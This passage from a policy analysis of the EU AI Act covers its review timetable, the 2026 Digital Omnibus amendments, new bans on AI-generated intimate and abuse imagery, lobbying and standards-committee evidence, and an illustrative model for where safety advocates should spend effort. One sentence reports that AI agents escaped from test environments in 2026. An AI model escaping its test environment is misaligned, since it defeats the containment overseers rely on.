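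| 2 August 2028, then every four years | New high-risk areas, transparency duties, and supervision and governance | Only through supervision and governance |
| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources | Yes |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Progress on standards for energy-efficient GPAI models | Yes, but only on energy |
| 2 August 2028, then every three years | Voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that aren't high-risk | No |
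| About 1 November 2028 | The Commission's delegated powers | Yes, including the compute threshold and the designation criteria |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it | Yes |
| 2 August 2031 | Enforcement in the first years | Yes |

The annual checks are the most frequent reviews, but they have the least effect on frontier models. A new ban could cover a chatbot, but it couldn't require the chatbot's developer to test the underlying model. The AI Office must also develop a "participative methodology" for assessing risk in these reviews. This may give outsiders a way to contribute, but only on high-risk uses, banned practices and transparency duties for AI systems.

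The evaluation of the AI Office is the first scheduled review that matters much for frontier models. The Commission must say whether to "upgrade" the Office, strengthen its enforcement powers and give it more resources. By then, the Office will have had its powers over models for two years. Advocates could record how many models it evaluated, how long companies took to answer its requests, and which investigations stalled because it lacked powers or staff. Such a record would be more persuasive than a general complaint that the Office is too small.

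The November 2028 date comes from the amended Article 97, which requires the Commission to report at least nine months before its current powers expire at the start of August 2029. The European Parliament or the Council can then oppose renewal until about 1 May 2029. If the powers lapsed, nobody could update the compute threshold without a new law, which would be a poor result for advocates. But if the Commission still hasn't added capability benchmarks by the time it reports, members of Parliament could use the report to ask why.

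The 2029 report covers every article, so any of the amendments above would fit, but the Commission has to attach a proposal only "where appropriate". An agency is already under discussion. Euronews published *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) a month after the AI Office's powers over models began. An agency might be better protected from trade disputes and industrial policy than a Commission department. But setting one up could occupy the current staff for a year or two when they should be supervising companies.

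#### How late would a 2029 amendment be?

The full evaluation is due about two months after the next European elections, normally held in June 2029. An outgoing Commission would publish it, and a new one would probably decide what to propose. Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on any amendment. The original Act took about 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and its GPAI duties began a year later. If the Commission proposed an amendment the day the evaluation was published, a new duty would apply in late 2033 at that pace, or in spring 2030 at the pace of the Omnibus, which took only eight months.

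Both dates are a long way off for anyone who expects the most dangerous models within a few years. But Article 112 lets the Commission propose amendments whenever it thinks them necessary, and the Omnibus shows that the official timetable may not matter much.

### How the Omnibus reopened the law

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, almost three years before the first of the 2028 reports was due. It argued that because standards and national authorities were running late, applying the rules for high-risk systems on time would burden companies more than expected. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council followed on 29 June, and both institutions signed the law on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied.

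That deadline probably helped the Commission, because rejecting the package or negotiating for longer meant the rules might start without the standards companies were waiting for.

Most of the changes concern AI systems:

- The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months.
- Machinery moves out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must write comparable requirements into machinery law by August 2028.
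- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support this.
- A provider that decides its system isn't high-risk, although it is used in a high-risk area, must still register it but publishes less about it.
- Medium-sized companies get some of the simplified rules previously reserved for small ones.

The Omnibus also strengthened parts of the law. For example, it gave the AI Office the investigative powers over products described earlier and added two bans.

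In the chapter on GPAI models, it changed only the paragraph on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The 10^25 FLOP threshold, the designation procedure and the duties in Article 55 all stayed the same. The start date for enforcement also stayed the same, even though companies building high-risk systems got more than a year's delay. Outside that chapter, a new article lets model providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

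#### What industry didn't get

The best account of the failed requests comes from opponents of the law. In their joint position *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi and eight other groups, including Amnesty International and Access Now, describe intense pressure from industry and the German government to take AI in regulated products out of the Act's main regime. That campaign succeeded for machinery but not for other products, such as toys and medical devices. Industry also failed to remove the fundamental-rights impact assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out, although the final text lets those users refer to their data-protection assessments. Civil society groups helped defeat the Commission's plan to abolish the registration duty for systems that providers classify as not high-risk.

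CCIA didn't get the higher compute threshold it wants either. But the Commission had preferred to keep that question out of the simplification package, so the threshold's survival is weak evidence that anyone defended it successfully. According to EDRi, machinery became the main point of dispute in the final negotiations. The GPAI chapter may have avoided being weakened mostly because the powerful actors were focused on other issues, and advocates can't count on that happening again.

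Critics who think the Act is too strict were also disappointed by the Omnibus. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus was "more cosmetic than real" because it mainly bought time. If many companies and governments agree, they will press for another round of changes before the delayed rules apply.

### How a ban got in without a scheduled review

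The two new bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The second ban mainly targets "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026. EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026) reported this date for the ban on intimate imagery. Companies had to comply about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus and less than five months after the law was signed.

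The bans are useful to safety advocates because they contain something that Article 55 lacks: a condition under which a company may not release a product. A provider breaks the rule if it places a system on the market to make the prohibited material. It also breaks the rule if all of the following are true:

1. The system's design or abilities make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
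2. Users can produce it without significant technical modification.
3. The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

A recital gives examples of safeguards, including data cleaning, training the system to refuse, filters and abuse detection. Under the recital, whether safeguards are adequate depends on the state of the art and on whether they demonstrably work.

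An amendment on biological weapons could use the same structure. It could forbid providers from placing a GPAI model on the market if the model lacks adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly gives novices substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. The Act would then contain a limit that companies couldn't define for themselves, though officials and courts would still have to decide what counts as substantial help.

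Copying the text unchanged would leave two gaps. The condition about technical modification could excuse a company that published weights whose safeguards anyone could remove with a little fine-tuning, so a rule on weapons would have to cover easy, well-known modifications. And the recital says the ban shouldn't stop providers from developing the underlying capabilities, so the ban applies only when a system is released or used. A similar rule for models wouldn't cover a dangerous model kept in-house. The drafters would also need an exception for safety testing, like the one in the recitals for testers who check whether a system complies with the ban on child abuse material.

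#### EDRi's objection

EDRi agrees that the harms are severe but objects to how the bans became law. The Act already had a procedure for reviewing banned practices every year. Instead, lawmakers rushed the bans into a package meant only for technical simplification, without adequate public consultation, especially with the people affected. EDRi warns that any political majority could use the same shortcut to remove safeguards. It also fears that a broad ban could lead companies to block lawful sexual content, and doesn't want providers of general-purpose systems held liable just because someone jailbroke them.

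Lawmakers had a partial answer, since the Omnibus cites the annual review in Article 112 as a reason for amending the list, but citing the review isn't the same as carrying it out. The review doesn't let anyone change the list faster or with fewer votes, because Parliament and the Council would have had to pass an amendment either way. The scheduled route does offer a public assessment beforehand and more time to notice bad drafting.

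Safety advocates can't easily dismiss the objection about process, because a rushed process could also produce changes they oppose. If they support a rushed amendment on biological weapons, they will have a weaker argument against a rushed increase in the compute threshold. They could reduce the problem by publishing their wording well in advance and inviting criticism, so that lawmakers in a hurry would at least have text that others have tested.

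### What the Commission plans next

The Commission is also conducting a Digital Fitness Check, which examines a group of related laws together for overlaps, contradictions and unnecessary costs. Its findings can justify the next proposal, though the check doesn't change any law. EDRi expects companies to use it as they used the Omnibus, by presenting safeguards as burdens and then asking for delays and exemptions. A separate omnibus on data law could also make it easier to use personal data for AI development.

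Official signals in November 2026 pointed towards further simplification of EU digital law. Executive Vice-President Virkkunen intends to continue a "deep cleaning" of digital legislation, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*. In *EU-kommissionen fortsätter förenklingsarbetet på det digitala området*, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv welcomed the Commission's 2027 work programme because the programme explicitly names digital law as an area for further simplification. Neither announcement named an amendment to the AI Act, and the Commission does not appear to have proposed another by early December.

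For frontier models, the political mood is less clear. LaCasse's *Frontier AI curbs, children's social media restrictions among priorities* reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised in her September State of the Union address to work towards stronger guardrails. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported that she also called for controlling the speed of development. But Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) summarises a late September New York Times report that von der Leyen and the other commissioners hadn't decided whether to tighten regulation and were worried about the economic and geopolitical costs if other countries didn't follow.

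Uuk also reports that some members of the European Parliament want to add liability rules to the Act. Parliament can ask the Commission to propose such rules, but it can't formally start the legislation itself. Once the Commission has put forward a bill, members can propose amendments, so they could also use a simplification package that touches the Act to push for stricter rules.

### Prepare amendments or defend the text?

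EDRi argues for defending the Act's existing safeguards. It thinks the Commission should have supported the law with guidance, resources and enforcement instead of reopening it. If companies can get safeguards changed before they apply, it argues, implementation becomes "a de facto second legislative arena", which favours whoever can send lobbyists to Brussels, Berlin and Paris at the same time. During the Omnibus, EDRi says, the Commission relied heavily on talks with industry, neglected the Advisory Forum and produced no robust impact assessment.

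Some safety groups have also put existing rules first. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell. It calls for full enforcement of the current rules and the capacity to verify companies' claims about matters such as compute use and test results, but not for reopening the Act. That makes sense while the first investigations are pending, because companies could use a debate about new duties to argue that the current law doesn't contain them.

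The Omnibus gives reason for caution, but it doesn't show that every reopening of the Act weakens the rules for frontier models. It weakened the high-risk safeguards, but it left the duties for models unchanged and gave the AI Office more powers. Its new bans also show that lawmakers will add a strict rule at short notice when a harm is visible and somebody can describe the rule clearly. Loss of control is now much easier to explain to legislators than it was when they wrote the Act, because agents escaped from test environments in 2026. Still, the Omnibus is only one package, and a future one could target the GPAI chapter directly.

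Much of the disagreement disappears once advocates separate preparing for a reopening of the GPAI chapter from asking for one. Suppose, for illustration, that a reopening has a 30% chance of strengthening the rules and a 70% chance of weakening them by a similar amount. Asking for one would be a bad bet, but the Commission may reopen the chapter whatever advocates want. If good preparation raised the chance of stronger rules from 30% to 40%, it would be worth doing even though weaker rules would still be more likely. The argument fails if publishing amendments makes a reopening more likely. A few technical drafts from small non-profits probably wouldn't do that, but a public campaign to rewrite Article 55 might.

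In 2027, advocates should therefore give priority to defending the GPAI chapter. They should answer consultations on the fitness check, watch every digital simplification proposal for changes to the chapter, and ask friendly governments to oppose reopening it. The amendments in the table above could take a lawyer and a technical specialist a month or two to draft, and a few days a year to keep current. The drafts would also help advocates defend the chapter in negotiations, where a group that can offer a narrow alternative usually gets further than one that can only object.

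Advocates need to start collecting evidence earlier for the 2028 evaluation of the AI Office, because two years of delays and staff shortages are hard to reconstruct afterwards. The Commission will probably begin consulting by early 2028. Advocates who want a place in the 2029 evaluation should speak to parties and likely commissioners before the elections rather than wait for the August report.

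A defeat in court would justify asking for a reopening sooner. If the Court of Justice held that the duties begin only at release, advocates would have little left to protect on that point, and waiting until 2029 would leave internal models unregulated. They could ask for a short amendment on internal use alone, supported by the facts of the case, and try to keep the rest of the chapter out of the negotiation. Parliament and the Council wouldn't have to respect that limit, so advocates should first find out which governments would support it.

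## Where the cases conflict and what the evidence shows

Some of the arguments for the different venues contradict each other. The case for working on the compute threshold is strongest if much of the danger comes from models close to it, but that would weaken the case for working on the Code. Asking for amendments makes sense only if Parliament and the Council would strengthen the chapter on GPAI models rather than weaken it. There is some evidence on these questions, though campaign groups produced much of it and most of the academic research is about fields other than AI.

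### Which models are covered, or what providers must do?

The rules can do much about a model's risks only if they cover the model and impose strict enough duties. How much coverage and strictness each matter depends on where the risk is.

Suppose, for illustration, that the current duties cut the risk from each covered model by 20%, and that models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP account for a tenth of all the risk from frontier models. If the Commission raised the threshold and those models dropped out, the loss would be

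20% × 10% = 2 percentage points of total risk.

If a better Code raised the reduction from 20% to 23% for every covered model, the gain would be 3 percentage points. With these numbers, the content of the duties matters somewhat more than coverage, but coverage would matter more if the smaller models accounted for over 15% of the risk.

The largest developers would probably stay in the upper tier anyway, which is a reason to work on the content of the rules, but several developers of open-weight models could drop out of it.

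What companies lobby about gives a rough idea of what they expect to constrain them. Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* reports that CCIA, the technology trade body, complained in November 2025 that the Omnibus proposal had missed a chance to raise the "outdated compute threshold". Earlier that year, Meta called the second draft of the Code "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. A non-profit participant in the drafting said that companies resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation far less than the copyright rules, which have little to do with severe risks. Lobbying shows how much a rule burdens companies, which can be quite different from how much it improves safety.

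Testing models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP against the current flagships would settle much of this, if the testers removed the safeguards from open-weight models. It is harder to find out how much the duties change what companies do. The AI Office could compare the reports it receives with companies' practice before August 2025, but outsiders mostly see summaries.

### Can outsiders move technical decisions against better-funded companies?

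#### Money and staff

Digital companies and their associations declared spending €151 million on EU lobbying in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that want to limit corporate influence on EU law, calculated the totals from the companies' own entries in the EU Transparency Register. The groups' politics are therefore less of a concern for these totals than for their conclusions. Euronews (2025) reported that the ten biggest spenders, led by Meta, Microsoft and Apple, accounted for €49 million, up from €40 million two years earlier.

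The gap has probably widened since. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) counts only organisations that declare at least €1 million a year. In May 2026, the 23 technology organisations declared a total of €73 million, 58% more than the sector's biggest spenders in 2020.

Safety groups have far fewer resources. In September 2024, The Future Society, one of the groups behind the open letter on enforcement, declared the equivalent of two full-time lobbyists and a total budget of about €2 million, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024). Meta declares more than €10 million for EU lobbying, about five times The Future Society's entire budget.

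These figures are rough. Companies fill in the register themselves, and LobbyControl thinks some large ones under-report, while at least 16 of the 189 entries above €1 million look implausibly high. The entries also cover every EU law a company lobbies on, including competition and data protection, so they don't show how much companies spend on the rules for frontier models.

A small budget also doesn't prevent a group from meeting Commission officials. LobbyFacts lists five meetings about the AI Act between The Future Society and members of Commissioners' cabinets in the nine months to June 2024. That is good access for two full-time staff, although meetings don't necessarily change decisions.

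#### Who sits on the standards committee

JTC 21 doesn't publish a membership list, so Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) relied on LinkedIn and other websites, where it found 143 people who said they were members or were described as members by others.

| Affiliation | People found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
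| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory adds the first two rows and concludes that corporate interests hold 55% of the seats. The European Commission, by contrast, told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in a questionnaire from March 2025.

Both counts can be true. They probably differ in how they classify consultants, since an independent consultant may well tick "independent" on a form. If we group the table's 24 consultants with everyone else instead of with companies, the companies' share falls to 38% and everyone else's rises to 62%. Which count is fairer depends on who pays the consultants, and they don't have to disclose their clients.

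Neither source is strong. Consultants have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn, so Corporate Europe Observatory's sample may overrepresent them, though the organisation sees no reason to suspect bias. The committee's inclusiveness group ran the questionnaire, and people who care about inclusiveness may have been more likely to answer. JTC 21 has also grown. It had more than 200 experts when the LinkedIn study came out, according to the Commission, and later estimates exceed 1,000.

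Headcounts may not matter much. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote the text. National bodies cast the formal votes, and their committees look less balanced than JTC 21 itself. Civil society had 4% of the seats on the French committee and two of 89 on the British one. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several of these bodies, and one expert recalled that people from seven countries who supported the same point all had the same line manager.

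Even so, the companies lost an important fight over ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard that the Commission rejected. According to an expert on the committee, large technology companies had pushed hard to make it the European standard for quality management. Others objected that it dealt with an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products. The committee eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The objectors were outnumbered, but the wording of the Act supported them, and officials read it the same way. Winning took over a year, though, and added to the delay that companies later cited as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules.

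#### Who had access to the drafters of the Code

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also investigated the drafting of the Code, using interviews with participants and lobbying papers that companies sent to governments. The AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations. Companies that develop models got their own workshops with the chairs of the working groups, and US companies made up nearly half of the invitees.

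The other 350 or so organisations had only plenaries and working-group meetings. They submitted questions through an app, other participants voted on them, and officials normally took the top ten. Participants couldn't speak without a slot, and some had to apply for one before they had seen the document under discussion. Civil society got a single workshop, after the third draft. A participant from the rights group Article 19 said officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

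Most of these details come from unnamed participants who were unhappy with the process, and the AI Office hadn't replied when the investigation came out, but nobody seems to dispute that the separate workshops took place. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, a Tech Policy Press commentary, similarly complains that a few leading US companies had privileged access in the final weeks. Google, however, told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers, which was true of the number of organisations but not of their time with the drafters.

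Companies' access to the drafting process is easier to prove than their influence on the text. The best evidence of influence is that Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for large-scale discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made it one. The chairs might have done this anyway, since they also had to keep the list of risks within the Act's definition of systemic risk. The rules on outside testing became firmer between the first draft and the final text, although companies had resisted them too. Advocates concerned with severe risks therefore did better than the companies' access would suggest, perhaps because companies put more effort into copyright.

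#### What political scientists have found

Research on EU lobbying has produced mixed results. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups*, examined 70 legislative proposals that the Commission made between 2008 and 2010 and found that business got what it wanted much less often than citizen groups did. They suggest this is because most of the Commission's proposals at the time aimed to protect consumers or the environment, so business usually opposed them and citizen groups supported them.

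In technical rulemaking, the result was the reverse, with business far more influential than groups speaking for the general public. Joosen and Haverland studied 203 consultations by the EU's aviation safety agency between 2007 and 2017, recording how the agency responded to each of 26,468 attempts to change a draft rule. National regulators were also influential. Each consultation drew an average of about 130 requested changes, so just keeping up takes a lot of work.

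The difference is plausible because journalists and voters notice a new law on chemicals, and politicians don't want to be seen siding with the polluter. Hardly anyone except maintenance companies follows a consultation on aircraft maintenance. Some of the changes businesses won in aviation may also be corrections that everyone would welcome. For example, an airline that points out an unworkable inspection interval counts as influential even if passengers are no less safe.

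Most open decisions on frontier models resemble the aviation rules more than the chemicals law. The Code's review is the closest match, because the companies already meet the AI Office regularly. A change to the compute threshold would be a technical act too, but two large governments have made it political.

Advocates who wait for the public consultation on the threshold are also taking a risk, because the Commission might not hold one. Strömvik and Verheij compiled a database of all 1,254 delegated acts that the Commission adopted between 2010 and 2021, and found that it often didn't open the draft to the usual four weeks of public feedback. It would probably do so for an act as contested as the one on the threshold.

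So outsiders can influence technical decisions, but not by trying to submit as many comments as companies do. The clearest success, over ISO/IEC 42001, came from using the Act's text to make an argument that officials could adopt as their own. The aviation study suggests enlisting national regulators, who have more influence than campaigners.

Researchers could answer the question with better records. If the AI Office published every submission to the Code's 2027 review along with the old and new text, they could repeat the aviation study on that review. For standards, they would need at least the members' affiliations. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026) notes that the Court of Justice has required access to finished standards but hasn't ruled on access to agendas, minutes or lists of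 participants.

### Does expert evidence or political pressure move the Commission more?

The Omnibus is the strongest example of pressure. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* looked at the 13 Commissioners involved in simplifying EU law. Business accounted for 84% of their meetings in 2025 and civil society for 7.8%. Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis leads the work, and 182 of his 184 meetings were with business. The Good Lobby campaigns for more equal access to policymakers, but the gap is too large to depend much on its interpretation.

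The Commission tested ideas for its digital omnibus in five workshops called "reality checks". LobbyControl counts 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 attendees. When the Commission reopened laws on sustainability, agriculture and migration under similar pressure, the Ombudsman found maladministration, partly because the decisions fell short of the standards for evidence-based lawmaking (Euronews, 2025). That finding doesn't cover the AI Act, but it shows that the Commission will act quickly under pressure, before it has gathered the evidence.

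However, the companies also had a case that anyone could check. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the industry lobby DIGITALEUROPE, correctly cited missing guidance, as well as the delays in standards and in naming national authorities that the Commission had cited. The head of TIC Council, which represents the firms that check products against the Act, told Armangau that many governments had missed their deadline for naming authorities, even though her members would have earned money if the rules had applied on time.

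CCIA wanted a higher compute threshold from the same package and got only the delay, so pressure alone can't explain the result. The delay solved a problem that had an August 2026 deadline, while there was no such deadline for changing the 10^25 threshold. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Commission preferred to handle the threshold separately.

Erben and colleagues, two large governments and the industry all want the threshold raised, but nothing has happened. This also counts against the view that experts run the Commission. Expert advice and political pressure together don't seem to be enough when officials have more urgent work.

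Experts have done better with decisions that were already under way. The Commission accepted the technical objections to ISO/IEC 42001 despite considerable corporate pressure. Members of the scientific panel contributed questions to the information requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews (2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code in spring 2025. The independent chairs still finished the Code three months later with the safety chapter in place.

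So pressure may mostly determine whether and when the Commission acts, while experts have more say over the content. This conclusion rests on a handful of cases, and companies clearly influenced the content of the Code too. If it is right, a group with excellent test results still needs a government, a deadline or an incident to get a decision started, and it should have those results ready beforehand because officials in a hurry use the evidence they already have.

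The eventual act on the threshold will be a good test of whether research or national governments have more influence on the Commission. Suppose the scientific panel publicly recommended adding capability benchmarks, while France and Germany continued to ask only for a higher threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold without adding the benchmarks, advocates would have reason to move effort from research to lobbying governments.

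### Is it better to seek stronger rules or defend existing ones?

The Omnibus negotiations provide evidence for both cases. The Commission wanted to make it easier for companies to process sensitive personal data when looking for bias in their systems. In January 2026, Cyprus, which chaired the Council's meetings, drafted a more cautious compromise, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act*. The draft restored the condition that the processing must be strictly necessary. Several governments then asked for more safeguards, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. Portugal wanted companies to consult the national data-protection authority every time they used the exception, and Latvia wanted stronger security. The final law kept the strict-necessity condition.

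The defence worked here because it came from national governments. Civil society groups had objected to the same provision, but they don't have votes in the Council.

The new ban on AI-generated intimate images also needed a government to back it, and Spain proposed it. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records what other member states thought in February 2026. Belgium, Ireland and Slovenia supported the ban, though Belgium insisted that it mustn't delay the package. Finland opposed adding any new ban, because it might complicate the negotiations and push adoption too close to August. Although the ban got through, their worry about time was reasonable, since negotiators failed to reach a deal in April and needed a second attempt in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

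Hardly any of the objections in these comments were about whether the images should be legal. An amendment on frontier models would be harder to pass, because governments disagree about the substance as well as the timing, and companies worth trillions would oppose it.

The research by Dür and colleagues is less encouraging for advocates than its title suggests. Citizen groups did well when the Commission was proposing protective laws. If the side that agrees with the Commission's proposal tends to win, business should do better now that the Commission is proposing simplification. The Council's changes to the Omnibus show that business won't automatically do better, but advocates still have reason not to ask for a proposal before knowing what the Commission would put in it.

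This is a reason to use different tactics in different venues. The AI Office will review the Code by July 2027 regardless, so advocates lose nothing by asking for a stricter Code in that review, and companies will certainly ask for a weaker one. Requesting an early update would be riskier. Most guidance can be made stricter without putting existing text at risk, so it is a good place to ask for ambitious changes. The Act's GPAI chapter is closed to amendment for now, and asking to improve it could help reopen it.

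That advice would change if a simplification proposal opened the chapter to changes anyway, or if a government offered to sponsor a narrow amendment, as Spain did with its ban.

### Comparing influence per month of work

Even if the answers above were certain, they wouldn't tell a small group where to spend the next few months. For that it needs to consider effort as well:

influence per person-month = chance of a decision in the period × change in the chance of a good outcome × size of the effect ÷ person-months.

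The table applies this to the compute threshold and the Code's next review, up to the end of 2027. A good outcome for the threshold would keep dangerous models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in the upper tier, for instance through capability benchmarks. A good outcome for the Code would be an update that makes it reduce risk by 23% instead of 20%. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Compute threshold | Code's next review |
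|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decision by the end of 2027 | 60% | 80% |
| Change in the chance of a good outcome | 10 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Size of the effect | 2 points of total risk | 3 points of total risk |
| Person-months | 3 | 6 |
| Influence per person-month | 0.04 points | 0.02 points |

For the threshold, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.10 × 2 ÷ 3 = 0.04, and for the Code it is 0.8 × 0.05 × 3 ÷ 6 = 0.02. Both have a total expected benefit of 0.12 points, but the threshold scores higher because the work takes half as long.

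A decision is more likely on the Code than on the threshold because the Code's review has a fixed date, although the review could end without new text. In the table, advocates have less influence over the Code because the large companies talk to the AI Office regularly and can refuse to sign what they dislike. Many national experts may not have made up their minds about the threshold, so new test results could matter. Three months is enough for a submission and a round of meetings if someone else has already run the tests. A group that had to run them itself could easily need six months and would lose its advantage.

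The most important assumption is the share of total risk that comes from models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The calculation uses 10%, but a well-informed person could defend almost any figure from 2% to 30%.

| Share of total risk | Size of the effect | Threshold, per person-month | Code, per person-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 points | 0.008 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 1 point | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 2 points | 0.04 | 0.02 |
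| 30% | 6 points | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The Code is the better choice below 5%, but at 30% the threshold is six times as good as the Code. The other assumptions can change less. The chance that the review produces an update can rise only from 80% to 100%, which would raise the Code's result to 0.025. Doubling advocates' influence over the Code would make the two options equal, but the record of who had access to the drafters gives little reason to expect that.

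The comparison also depends on how well the current duties work. If they cut risk by 5% instead of 20%, keeping a model in the upper tier is worth only a quarter as much, and the threshold's result falls to 0.01. The Code would then have the higher result, if better wording could still deliver its three points. Someone who thinks companies treat the Code as paperwork should therefore hesitate to spend months keeping more models under it, and should also ask whether new wording would work any better.

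The formula counts every month as equally productive, although the first well-aimed memo usually achieves more than the tenth. It also leaves out overlap between the two projects. Test results on smaller models would support capability benchmarks for the threshold and could then be reused as evidence in the Code's review, so doing both takes less than nine months.

A group can make a first estimate of the most important figure with little effort. It can use published results to roughly compare some open-weight models of this size with the flagships, then improve the estimate with a few weeks of testing on biology and cyberattacks. If the smaller models turn out to be far behind, the group will still have time to write proposals for the Code before spring 2027.
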